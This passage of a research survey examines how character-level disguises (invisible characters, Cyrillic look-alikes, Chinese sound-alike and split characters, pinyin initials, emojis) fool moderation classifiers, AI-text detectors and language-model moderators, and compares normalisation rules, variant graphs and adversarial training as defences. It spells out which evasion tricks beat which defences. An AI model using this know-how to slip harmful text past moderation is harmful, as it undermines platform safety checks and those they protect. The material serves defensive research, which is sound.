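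NFKC leaves ordinary keyboard characters, zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters alone. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured what its failure to map look-alikes means for a detector of AI-written text. Look-alikes fooled the detector 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC. A table that mapped them to Latin letters cut this to 2%. (The detector was poor in other ways, and at its default threshold it labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as machine-generated.)

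NFKC can also destroy meaning. It turns "2⁵" into "25", and the Unicode Consortium warns developers not to apply it blindly to arbitrary text.

**Removing invisible and control characters.** Whoever writes this rule has to decide which characters count as invisible. A rule that deletes everything in Unicode's "format" category removes zero-width spaces but misses variation selectors, which are invisible characters that set which version of a symbol appears, because Unicode puts them in a different category.

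Deletion is also the wrong remedy for some control characters. If a writer adds a letter and then a backspace, the reader doesn't see the letter, but deleting only the backspace leaves it in the text. Deleting a code that reverses the display order leaves the letters in an order the reader never saw. The program has to apply these codes as a screen would before discarding them.

**Look-alike tables.** The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) lists confusable characters, each with a prototype it resembles. To compare two strings, a program separates the accents from the letters in each, deletes characters that have no visible form, replaces every remaining character with its prototype, and separates the accents again. The result is the string's skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. The word "doctor" spelled with a Cyrillic "о" has the same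 skeleton as "doctor" in Latin letters. The full procedure first puts the characters in display order.

The Consortium designed skeletons for comparing names, such as web addresses, not for people to read. A skeleton replaces the digit "1" with its prototype, the letter "l", so "A1" becomes "Al". The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts about 6,565 entries in the confusables list. One of the 31 disagreements is the old long "ſ", which NFKC turns into "s" and the confusables list turns into "f", so the result depends on which step runs first. The list also lacks some look-alikes, including certain small capitals.

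A longer table isn't necessarily a better defence, because removing a strange character only helps if the rule puts the right one in its place and leaves ordinary text alone. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared the full Unicode list with a shorter, hand-picked table, again on detectors of AI-written text. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters and the short table 61.8%, but the full list didn't restore detection. It also rewrote 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table. On unaltered human writing, the full list increased false accusations for four of nine detectors, while the short table did so for none.

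The stage at which the rules run also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes another detector whose builders at first normalised both the training texts and the texts to be classified. The training texts included altered examples, and normalising them kept the model from learning from the alterations. The detector did better when the builders trained it on raw text and normalised only the texts to be classified.

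### A normaliser and the people who tried to beat it

Three researchers at Meta and the University of Waterloo built a normaliser for moderation and tested it on hate speech. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, gave it three groups of rules:

- For inserted characters, it counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are more than a set number and the word doesn't look like a web address, it removes them and joins the single letters that remain.
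- For replaced characters, it looks up each one in tables of look-alikes and decorative fonts.
- For censored words, it uses a list of terms that people often write with some letters starred out. If "doctor" were on the list, "d\*\*\*\*r" would become "doctor", even if the writer meant "dancer".

The table gives the average score of five versions of RoBERTa on one test set. These classifiers were trained on hate speech that people had written to fool earlier versions.

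| Alteration | Without the normaliser | With the normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike characters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Similar digits or symbols | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Split words | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The normaliser restored all or nearly all of the score when a table or deletion rule could undo the alteration exactly. It recovered much less from inserted punctuation and spaces, because these also occur in normal writing and the rules can't always distinguish the two. It had no working rule for the last three alterations, but it did not lower the score on them or on unaltered text.

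The earlier training on hard examples had not protected the classifiers. The version from the first round of training lost 23 points when tested on text with invisible characters, and the version trained on all the data lost 33. A classifier evidently learns little about unusual character codes from examples written by people who try to fool it by changing what they say.

Bitton and colleagues also ran one of the few adaptive tests of a normaliser. Members of a cybersecurity team wrote 98 altered examples of hate speech. In the first half of the session they relied on their own knowledge, and in the second half they had the normaliser's code and tried to get past it. On these texts, the normaliser raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the team's changes resembled typing errors or replaced letters with digits or symbols, which the rules didn't cover. The team also repeated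 letters and replaced words with emojis.

The paper calls the protection against such adversaries sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 1.8 points. But it gives no scores for the unaltered texts, so some of the failures may come from difficult wording rather than the spelling. It also doesn't report the two halves of the session separately, so readers can't tell how much the code helped.

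After such a failure, rules are easier to update than a trained model, provided that a rule can handle the new trick. A developer only has to write and test one more function, whereas retraining requires collecting or generating altered examples, training the model again and redeploying it.

### Rules frozen before the test

The people writing the rules usually know which attacks will appear in the test. *Antares-Smaug*, a November 2026 study from Intel, tested rules on attacks they were not written for. The target was Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability for each option in a list, such as the possible labels for a customer message. One version of Laya, which the researchers had trained further, correctly labelled 87.1% of the 566 texts in the test set.

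The researchers split their attacks into families that a defence could use and families held out from it. The available character family had typing errors, capital letters, Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters and zero-width spaces after 30% of characters. The held-out family had twelve other Unicode tricks, including soft hyphens, variation selectors, added accents, wide letters and Greek look-alikes.

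The researchers then wrote two sets of rules. They based the first only on the attack families available to them. Its character rules deleted zero-width spaces and replaced Cyrillic look-alikes inside Latin words. The researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of this code before any held-out result existed and didn't change the code afterwards. They also wrote the second set before seeing results, but they knew the full list of attacks. It applied NFKC normalisation, deleted all format and control characters, variation selectors, and accents added to Latin letters, and replaced both Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes.

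The table shows the share of previously correct answers that the twelve held-out tricks made wrong, and how each set of rules affected accuracy on unaltered text.

| Model | No rules | Frozen rules | Informed rules | Change on unaltered text (frozen / informed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, further trained | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% | 0.0 / 0.0 points |
| Laya, as released | 36.2% | 25.2% | 2.3% | 0.0 / −0.4 points |

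The frozen rules prevented about a third of the losses, and the informed rules prevented nearly all of them.

Even that third may owe little to protection against new tricks. Three of the held-out edits appear to use the same characters as the available family, only more or less densely. A zero-width space after every character cost the further-trained model 72% of its right answers, Cyrillic look-alikes for every possible letter cost 57%, and Cyrillic look-alikes for a tenth of the letters cost 5.7%. If the frozen rules had undone these three edits completely and done nothing about the other nine, the average loss would have fallen by

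(72 + 57 + 5.7) / 12 = 11.2 points,

which is the drop from 34.9% to 23.7%. The paper doesn't make this calculation, and the match could be partly a coincidence. But it fits how such rules work. A rule against zero-width spaces deletes any number of them from any word, and it does nothing about a soft hyphen.

An attacker could switch from zero-width spaces to soft hyphens without doing less damage. At the same density, the model lost 36.5% of its right answers to zero-width spaces and 41.0% to soft hyphens. The researchers had predicted that look-alikes would do more harm than either, but the model lost only 19.7% to Cyrillic look-alikes.

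A static rule written from examples of attacks covered only the characters in those examples, as the claim about static defences predicts. The informed rules are also static, but almost none of the attacker's tricks worked against them, because they covered many tricks by category. NFKC replaces wide letters with ordinary ones even if the person applying it never thought of them as an attack, and someone who deletes all format characters doesn't need to know which one a spammer will pick. A careful builder could get most of these rules from the Unicode standard.

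A builder who has read the Unicode standard but not the attack list would probably get a result between these two, and closer to the informed rules for characters that the standard groups together. The protocol stopped the people who wrote the frozen rules from using what they knew about Unicode, so that result understates how well static rules can work. The people who wrote the informed rules could see the test's contents, and the paper treats their result as an upper bound.

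Attackers can't add characters to Unicode. New ones arrive with public releases of the standard, so the builder can update the table in time. They also appear much more slowly than invented spellings. In the spam experiment, a table that listed the substituted letters should have closed most of the 19.8-point gap on look-alikes without retraining.

The study is limited in that language models wrote both the texts and their labels, and all versions of Laya share one design. The same few people also wrote the attacks and the defences by hand, so another team's twelve tricks would give different percentages. The character edits were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for one that would get past the informed rules.

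### Training on character noise instead

*Antares-Smaug* also tested whether training could do the same job as normalisation rules. The researchers trained Laya on 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones. The extra examples were plain repeats in the control model and the same texts with the available character noise added in another. Any difference between the two models should come from the noise rather than the amount of training.

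The training reduced losses from the family of tricks it used by only 5.8 points. On the twelve held-out Unicode tricks, it reduced losses by 3.7 points from about 35%, compared with 33.4 points for the informed rules. It also made the model 6.2 points more vulnerable to irrelevant boilerplate added to a text. Two runs of the same ordinary training differed by 1.1 points on average, so the gain on the held-out tricks is probably real but small. The researchers trained each noise-hardened model only once.

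Training helped far more in Salman and colleagues' spam experiments. Their messages may have kept more intact clues, and their classifier had more altered copies to learn from. The *Antares-Smaug* result therefore doesn't show that training on character noise is useless in general.

Token counts help explain the difference between rules and training. Across 16 character edits, the rank correlation between answers lost and growth in tokens was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical orderings. With wide letters, which broke the text into many more tokens, the model lost 71% of its right answers. With a control code that reverses the display order, which adds hardly any tokens, it lost 2.6%. When a rule restores the original characters, it also restores the original tokens, so the model can use everything it learned from normal text. A model trained on noise has to learn what thousands of rare fragments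 mean, and 761 examples contain few of them.

Normalisation rules and retraining can work together. Bitton and colleagues recommend rules for character tricks and retraining for changes of wording. In *Antares-Smaug*, a model with both the informed rules and training on all the available families lost 9.1% of its answers to a mixture of character edits and boilerplate. It lost 16.0% with the training alone, and the further-trained model lost 17.1% with the rules alone.

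### What rules can't reach, and what they cost other languages

A normalisation rule works only if the text contains a character that is out of place. The zero in "d0ctor" is an ordinary digit, and a rule that turned every "0" into "o" would also change prices and phone numbers. A program could make such changes only inside words, but it would then have to distinguish "b4" as a seat number from "b4" meaning "before". Typing errors, sound-alikes and newly invented spellings often contain no unusual characters, so undoing them takes a spelling corrector or a trained model.

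The other limit is that a character used to disguise text in one language can be necessary in another. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "a letter" when it contains a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" when it doesn't. In Sinhala, deleting a zero-width joiner spoils the normal written form of "Sri Lanka". The Consortium's rules for names therefore allow these characters only in particular contexts, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect. A moderation system could apply the same rules instead of deleting them all, though the rules are more complicated and still allow some strings that look alike.

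Removing accents defeats the attack on OCR, but it also turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already). The informed rules in *Antares-Smaug* did no measurable harm to unaltered text, and 120 of the 566 texts were in languages other than English. But those texts had only three possible labels, and the correct label seldom depends on one accent. Bitton and colleagues tested their normaliser only on English.

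Look-alike tables pose the same problem for whole alphabets. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists entirely of letters that resemble Latin ones, and a table applied to every message would turn it into the English word "cop". The frozen rules in *Antares-Smaug* avoided this by replacing Cyrillic letters only inside Latin-script words, but this also leaves English words untouched if every letter is Cyrillic, as in the Consortium's example "ѕсоре".

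## Benchmarks on Chinese text and large language models

In Chinese text, attackers usually replace a character with another ordinary Chinese character, so a normalisation rule has no unusual character to detect. This makes Chinese a hard test for static defences, and much recent work on language models as moderators uses it.

### Variants made of valid characters

*RoCBert* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 科比 (Kēbǐ), the Chinese name of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. A writer can swap the first character for one that sounds alike (克比) or the second for one that looks alike (科此). A writer can also split both characters into their parts (禾斗匕匕), write the name in pinyin, the standard romanised spelling ("kebi"), or combine these methods ("keb1").

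An English spelling corrector can start by looking for strings that aren't in a dictionary. That doesn't work here, because 克, 此, 禾 and 斗 are all real characters. Looking up whole words is also harder, because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program must first decide where each one begins and ends.

Su and colleagues' model has 14,642 Chinese characters in its vocabulary, and they count only about 400 pinyin syllables, ignoring tones. On average, about 37 characters share each syllable, so a two-character word has about 1,300 possible sound-alike spellings. Many of these use rare characters that would slow a reader down, but plenty don't.

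### A graph of known variations

Xiong, Qing and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* that adding altered examples to the training data has two weaknesses against character-variant attacks. It protects only as far as the examples cover the possible variants, and covering them may require an exhaustive, resource-intensive search. The altered texts also differ so much from normal ones that training on them can make the model worse at normal text.

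Their alternative stores the variations in a graph. Each link connects two characters, or a character and its pinyin, and has a label for the type of variation. The sound links come from a pronunciation library and the look-alike links from a program that compares images of characters. The graph is used in three steps:

1. A language model estimates how probable each character is in its context, and the program marks a fixed share of the least probable ones as suspicious.
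2. The program looks up which original characters each suspicious one could stand for.
3. It attaches these candidates to the end of the message, with labels for the type of variation. Each candidate can exchange information only with the suspicious character it belongs to, so wrong candidates disturb the rest of the message less.

For example, a parcel notice might contain 筷递 ("chopstick delivery") instead of 快递 ("express delivery"). The character for "chopstick" is improbable in that context, and the graph lists 快 among the characters that sound the same. The classifier then receives both the original message and the suggestion. A spelling corrector would have to replace the character, and a wrong replacement might hide the evidence. Zhu and colleagues found this problem with English typing errors.

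Xiong and colleagues also trained their models to use the graph by altering ordinary text with it and having the models predict which characters had changed, which method had been used, and what the original characters were.

They tested text altered using the graph itself and text altered by Argot, an attack on Chinese text that other researchers had designed. The table shows the drop in points, calculated from their scores, that each kind of alteration caused for an ordinary Chinese BERT and for RoCBert, which had already trained on altered text.

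| Model and task | Graph's own alterations, without → with the defence | Argot, without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese BERT, classifying news titles | 3.4 → 0.4 | 4.4 → 1.4 |
| Chinese BERT, matching questions | 4.5 → 1.5 | 9.5 → 6.8 |
| RoCBert, classifying news titles | 1.3 → 0.2 | 4.4 → 2.9 |
| RoCBert, matching questions | 3.3 → 0.8 | 8.3 → 6.8 |

The defence removed 67% to 89% of the loss from the graph's own alterations, but only 18% to 68% of the loss from Argot. Scores on unaltered text rose or fell by less than one point.

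The graph is a list of known variants and works best on those it lists. It has no links for split characters, pinyin initials or emojis, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that there may be attacks their experiments didn't cover. But the graph's builders did not have to collect the variants from attackers, because a pronunciation dictionary lists every exact sound-alike of a character, including those no spammer has used yet. The Unicode standard similarly lists characters that nobody has yet used in an attack. Some of the sound-based variants can therefore be listed in full in Chinese, unlike in English, though near-sound-alikes, regional pronunciations and new slang still cannot.

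The test closest to real use was on text messages from a live service, where people had disguised about 90% of the toxic messages. The defence raised the F1 score of the ordinary Chinese BERT from 82.8 to 85.9 and that of RoCBert from 85.9 to 87.6. The test set had only about 400 messages, so chance could explain part of these gains, although all three models tested improved.

An earlier defence also used a graph of sounds and shapes, together with altered training texts. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that this defence lowered the success rate of an unlimited attack by 59% and kept accuracy on unaltered text at 93.3%.

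### Learning from altered text and from mistakes

RoCBert introduces variants much earlier, during pretraining. Su and colleagues altered about 15% of the characters in each training sentence, the most they could change without making the sentence hard for people to read. They used nine types of alteration, sometimes several on the same character, and concentrated on the most informative characters. The model also receives each character's pronunciation and a small image of it.

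One part of the training teaches the model to represent a sentence and its altered copy by similar vectors. For sentence sᵢ with altered copy s̃ᵢ, the loss is

L(i) = −log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, s̃ᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(sᵢ, sⱼ) / τ) ].

Here sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the sum runs over the sentences in the training batch. The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the altered copy is closer to its original than the other sentences are. The model does not need to restore the original spelling, so it avoids the errors that a corrector would introduce.

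The table gives accuracy on classifying reviews as positive or negative. ChineseBERT also receives sounds and shapes, but did not train on altered text.

| Model | Unaltered | RoCBert's own alterations | Argot | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBERT | 91.3% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 63.2% |
| ChineseBERT | 91.0% | 60.1% | 47.8% | 65.7% |
| RoCBert | 91.5% | 81.6% | 68.4% | 83.1% |

RoCBert was not trained on texts from Argot or from TextFooler, which replaces whole words with similar ones, but it still scored about 20 points higher on each than the other models. Its protection therefore extends beyond the exact attack used in training. However, its training did include sound-alikes, look-alikes and synonyms, the same kinds of change that these attacks make. When Su and colleagues replaced these alterations with random noise inside the network, the noise rarely helped, so the builders had to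 know what kinds of change to expect, though not the exact attack.

RoCBert's advantage almost disappeared on real disguised messages from an online platform. RoCBert classified 87.1% correctly and the next-best model of the same size 85.9%, a difference of about five messages in a test set of 400. Su and colleagues attribute this to every model having trained on examples of what these users wrote. Training on recent examples from the platform apparently provided most of the benefit that RoCBert's special training provided elsewhere.

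*Learning from Mistakes* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the mismatch between the errors used to train spelling correctors and real errors. Developers usually generate training errors with a fixed procedure, but real errors are more varied. A corrector trained this way misses some real errors and changes some words that were already correct.

Their corrector rewrites the whole sentence, so it can also handle variants that change its length. During training, it produces several corrections of each altered sentence. A program ranks these by how close they are to the right answer, and the corrector is trained to favour the better ones. In use, a second measure favours output close to the input, to limit unnecessary changes.

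On sentences with a mixture of variants, the corrector reached an F1 score of 81.2, compared with 71.2 for the best earlier method. It made 33 unnecessary corrections and missed 134, while ordinary training led to 124 and 522. However, learning from mistakes contributed little to the improvement on this test. It raised F1 from 75.2 to 75.6, and the rule about staying close to the input raised it to 81.2. (On a summarisation task, the order was reversed and most of the gain came from the training.)

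Better correction improved moderation only slightly. On a Chinese dataset of offensive posts, alterations lowered BERT's accuracy from 93.1% to 80.5%, and the corrector raised it to only 82.4%. The corrector helped far more on English texts altered by 14 attack methods, raising accuracy at judging sentiment from 32.3% to 66.2%.

The method only partly narrows the mismatch. It learns from the corrector's wrong answers to errors that the builders created, so kinds of respelling the builders never thought of are still missing from the training data.

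### Eight ways to disguise a toxic sentence

General-purpose language models are trained on far more internet text than any of these systems, including a great deal of slang. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough to detect disguised toxic text. They altered the toxic words in 2,533 sentences from an existing collection in eight ways. Four native speakers checked the results, and the team discarded sentences that scored below 3 out of 5 for readability, which left 20,087.

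The tests covered nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-turbo. The last column shows the nine models' average detection rate with instructions in Chinese. The examples here are harmless.

| Alteration | Example | Readability | Toxic sentences detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86.2% |
| Traditional character | 乐 (happy) → 樂 | 4.5 | 89.7% |
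| Full pinyin | 生日 (birthday) → shengri | 4.4 | 79.4% |
| Shuffled characters | 海上 (at sea) → 上海 (Shanghai) | 3.8 | 77.5% |
| Emoji | 爱 (love) → ❤ | 3.9 | 73.6% |
| Split character | 树 (tree) → 木又寸 | 3.5 | 69.4% |
| Look-alike | 池 (pond) → 也 | 3.7 | 69.3% |
| Pinyin initials | 生日 (birthday) → sr | 3.5 | 56.5% |
| Sound-alike | 快递 (delivery) → 筷递 | 4.2 | 51.3% |

Sound-alikes were the hardest for the models but among the easiest for people, so an attacker who uses them to get past a defence gives up little readability. Pinyin initials are hard for both models and people because they are ambiguous. For example, "birthday" has the same initials as a phrase for killing someone, and the two can be distinguished only by context.

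Detection rates varied too much with the model and the language of the instructions for a single figure to describe language models in general. Qwen-turbo's detection rate fell by 5 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 24. GPT-4o detected 72.6% of the altered sentences with Chinese instructions and 44.3% with English ones.

### What ten examples taught GPT-4o-mini

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o-mini with a few examples of altered text. They either put the examples in the instructions or fine-tuned the model on them, which changes its parameters. They also tried instructing the model to look for signs of disguise, restore the original sentence and only then judge it.

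| GPT-4o-mini | Split characters | Pinyin initials | Emojis | Ordinary sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 59.0% | 50.5% | 73.5% | 2.7% |
| Ten examples of each type in the instructions | 87.1% | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples | 98.1% | 98.6% | 95.1% | 30.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 40 examples | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 31.3% |
| Told to restore the text first | 97.3% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 3.2% |

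After fine-tuning on ten examples, the model caught almost all the toxic sentences, but it also flagged nearly a third of the harmless ones. If 5% of posts were toxic and all of those contained split characters, fine-tuning would lower the share of flagged posts that are toxic from 53% to 14%, by the formula used for spam filters above.

Ten examples can't teach a model what thousands of disguised words mean. They can teach it that strange writing in a toxicity test usually gets the answer "toxic", and this is enough to catch almost every altered toxic sentence. Native speakers checked whether the fine-tuned model had understood the disguised words, and found that it had misread 74% of those with split characters and 63% of those with initials. It also flagged a post that used emojis to admire someone who runs five kilometres a day. (The percentages look like fractions of about 30 texts,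 so they are only rough.)

This suggests that the model learned to flag odd text rather than interpret its meaning, but fine-tuning may instead have made it more likely to label any text "toxic". Comparing its labels for altered and unaltered versions of the same harmless sentences would distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, the higher detection rate is not evidence that the model understands the text better.

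Asking the model to restore the text first gave nearly the same detection rates with few false alarms. GPT-4o-mini had evidently already learned much of what the task required, and the instructions helped it apply this. The instructions also listed the three types of alteration in the test, so this defence too was built for known types. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples, including many harmless ones, might work better than fine-tuning on ten, as Yang and colleagues point out about their small samples.

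### Altered and unaltered copies of the same text

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested models that had not been fine-tuned on variants. It used 980 texts, harmful and harmless, and compared each model's decision on the original with its decision on an altered copy. Pairing each text with its own copy removes differences that come from the choice of texts.

One of the two alterations splits a character into its Chinese parts, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. The other builds it from similar shapes in other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ. In a test of whether people could still read the results, two annotators saw 572 altered forms without any context and named the right character 99% of the time.

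Wang and colleagues also marked the words that decided each text's label, such as an insult or the group it targets. They altered only these words, only the rest of the text, or both. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and made 176,916 paired comparisons.

| Part of the text altered | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
|---|---|
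| Only the deciding words | 77.3% |
| Only the rest | 81.6% |
| Both | 68.3% |
| All conditions together | 75.7% |

Across all conditions, the share of harmful texts the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Altering only the words that didn't decide the label still raised false alarms by 4.8 points. A model that recognized the words despite the unusual characters would have classified those texts as before, so this supports the suspicion that models treat odd writing as a warning sign. Wang and colleagues advise against that because dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves.

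Although 24.3% of correct decisions became wrong, overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because many wrong decisions became right. Accuracy on unaltered text was only about 65% in the more tightly controlled part of the benchmark. If that holds for the whole benchmark, right answers that became wrong lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and wrong answers that became right raised it by about 11. Some of the texts were evidently borderline from the start. Two human annotators also often disagreed about the labels before reconciling them.

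Warning the models about disguised characters helped little. When the text used shapes from other scripts, the warning raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing the text as an image raised that share to 80.7%, but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.1% for text with split characters.

### Whether large models can read through noise

Maths problems are a stricter test of reading than moderation, because a general impression of the text isn't enough to solve them. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character of school maths problems to study ways to discourage cheating in online exams. The table shows the share of problems that each model solved.

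| Model | Unaltered | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The best model still solved seven in ten problems when three quarters of the characters were noise. Nobody had trained it to resist this alteration, so general ability can protect against variants that a developer never listed. But this protection varied widely between models, and one that did as well as the others on normal text could fail almost completely.

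The experiment also helps to separate two explanations of why variants reduce accuracy. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the unaltered text as single-character tokens, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Large models can therefore cope with broken-up words, but they have more trouble finding the real characters among the noise.

With one inserted character, telling the smaller Qwen model to remove the noise before answering raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, rewriting had often done more harm than good. A typing error can destroy information, but the inserted noise follows a regular pattern and leaves every original character in place, so a normalisation rule would restore every problem exactly.

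Ordinary typing errors still affect capable models. Zhu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 maths problems from 42% to 90%, but the score reached only 70% when a tenth of the words had letters swapped. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's score on a general knowledge test fell from 82.1% to 74.9% when 5% of the words had a typing error, and to 68.8% when 75% did. More than half of the drop had therefore occurred by the 5% error rate. Both models are older, and current ones may do better.

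Model size alone doesn't reliably predict robustness to altered text. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models within a family handled inserted characters better, but *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and resistance to typing errors among smaller open models. It suggests that the quality of the training data matters more.

### Understanding a text and classifying it

A moderation model can read a disguised message correctly and still misclassify it. In SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues asked each model to write down the visible characters, the message they stood for and a verdict, then identified the first mistake. Depending on how strictly they compared the texts, the model misread the visible characters in 17% to 34% of cases and failed to recover the message in 10% to 15%. In another 27% to 39%, it recovered the message but chose the wrong label. Given the low accuracy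 on unaltered text, many of these labelling errors would have occurred with normal spelling too, and no defence against respelling would fix them.

A model can also classify a message correctly without understanding it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of the coded language people use to avoid moderation, found that six of seven models reliably detected toxic messages disguised with emoticons, but only four could reliably reconstruct the messages. Detection alone may be good enough for a platform, as long as the same models don't flag harmless messages that contain emoticons.

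*Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) tested language models on sound-alike insults that people had posted on a large Chinese platform, many of which only roughly matched the original pronunciation. The models did poorly, and asking them to reason step by step could make their results worse. Instructions based on pinyin helped because they directed the model to the sound that the writer had kept. Yang and colleagues' instructions worked for a similar reason, and both approaches depend on someone knowing how the disguise works.

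All these tests use text that was disguised in advance. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts the rewording to the model's decisions, and found that even leading current models remain highly vulnerable to it on Chinese platform text. It also found that fine-tuning smaller models on a fixed set of moderation data helps little.

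## Observation: how real users respell words

Most of the tests so far used respellings that researchers wrote or generated. Users of a real platform choose their own, and they can also do things a test doesn't allow, such as making the same point with a picture. Instagram's attempt to suppress posts that promote eating disorders produced one of the few large records of how people respond when a platform starts blocking words.

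### Instagram's moderated tags

In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the hashtags that pro-eating disorder communities used, though people could still put those tags on posts. For other hashtags, it showed a warning and links to support services. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that begins before the change.

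Chancellor and colleagues started from 17 moderated tags and looked for altered versions of them. Chancellor told The Daily Dot that people often put the original tag and its variants on the same post so that others would learn what the new tag meant, which made the variants easier to find.

Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*, the university's 2016 summary of the study, reports an average of 40 variants per tag, or about 680 in all. One tag had 107. Use of the blocked tags fell sharply, and the variants that replaced them became more complex over time. If Instagram had blocked "doctor", for example, users might have moved from "docter", one edit away, to "dokktorr", three edits away.

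Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original ones. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, suggested that engagement rose because a search for one tag now brought up dozens of similar ones, each leading to more posts.

An observational study can't establish that the ban made things worse, despite the headline of the university's summary. The evidence that the ban caused the respelling is fairly good, since use of the blocked tags declined when Instagram acted and close copies replaced them. The evidence on engagement is weaker, because the people who adopted the variants may already have been the most committed members, with the darkest posts and the most attentive followers. Posts with many tags are also easier to find. A stronger design would follow the same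 users through the change and compare them with a similar community whose tags Instagram didn't block. Even that wouldn't show whether fewer newcomers came across the posts, which may have been the purpose of the ban.

Instagram also blocked only a list of exact strings, which is about the weakest static defence there is. Two of the four variants that Georgia Tech published are a single edit away from a blocked tag, so a spelling corrector would probably have caught them. The study is good evidence that people keep inventing variants and can still read them, but it doesn't test adversarial training or spelling correction, because Instagram's users didn't have to get past either.

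### Posts without tags

In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for posts that a hashtag search would miss. On Instagram, she searched for accounts with eating-disorder terms in their names or profile texts. On Tumblr, she followed related topics and looked at the accounts the platform then recommended. She coded 2,612 posts from 124 public accounts, and only 779 (about 30%) had any hashtags.

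Members recognised each other by other means, including the wording of their profiles and the visual style of their pictures. Some profiles denied any connection with such communities, which Gerrard reads partly as a message to moderators. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how users of video platforms similarly moved from banned words to images and sound, whose meaning changes with popular culture. Spelling defences cannot help here because no word is misspelt.

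Gerrard's sample is a snapshot, so it can't show that these people had used more tags before 2012. Plenty of posts on any subject have no tags, and people who state their interest in a profile may need them less than others do.

Instagram blocked certain terms in tag searches but not in searches for people, and she found the accounts because their profiles contained those terms, spelled normally. At least some users apparently saw no reason to disguise a word where the platform wasn't blocking it.

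The platforms' own recommendation systems could evidently group untagged posts too, though they did so to promote them. After Gerrard had browsed and saved some of this material, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest began to suggest more of it, and Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost daily.

### Respellings from 18 million texts

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected respellings from ordinary writing instead of inventing them. They took 18.3 million texts from nine sources that were likely to contain insults, among them tweets, Wikipedia and Reddit discussions, news comments and search queries. To find the respellings of a word, they combined two measures:

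- **Sound.** They extended Soundex, an old system for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits that stand for groups of similar sounds, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. The extended version can keep more of the opening letters, and it reads symbols such as "@" as the letters they resemble.
- **Spelling.** Among the words with the same sound code, they kept those within a set number of edits.

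"Doctor" and "docter" have the same phonetic code and are one edit apart, so a search for one would find the other. The method produced more than 600,000 respellings, including some that differ only in capitalization. Nobody knows why each writer chose a spelling, and the collection must include many typing errors and jokes. It also leaves out respellings that sound different from the original.

Le and colleagues then used the collection to attack text classifiers. Their program finds the words that most affect a classifier's decision and tries human respellings of each until the label changes. They tested it on versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The table gives the average attack success rate across the two models and three tasks, calculated from their results.

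| Source of the respellings | No added defence | Rules for accents and look-alikes | Rules and a spelling corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 80% | 81% | 74% |
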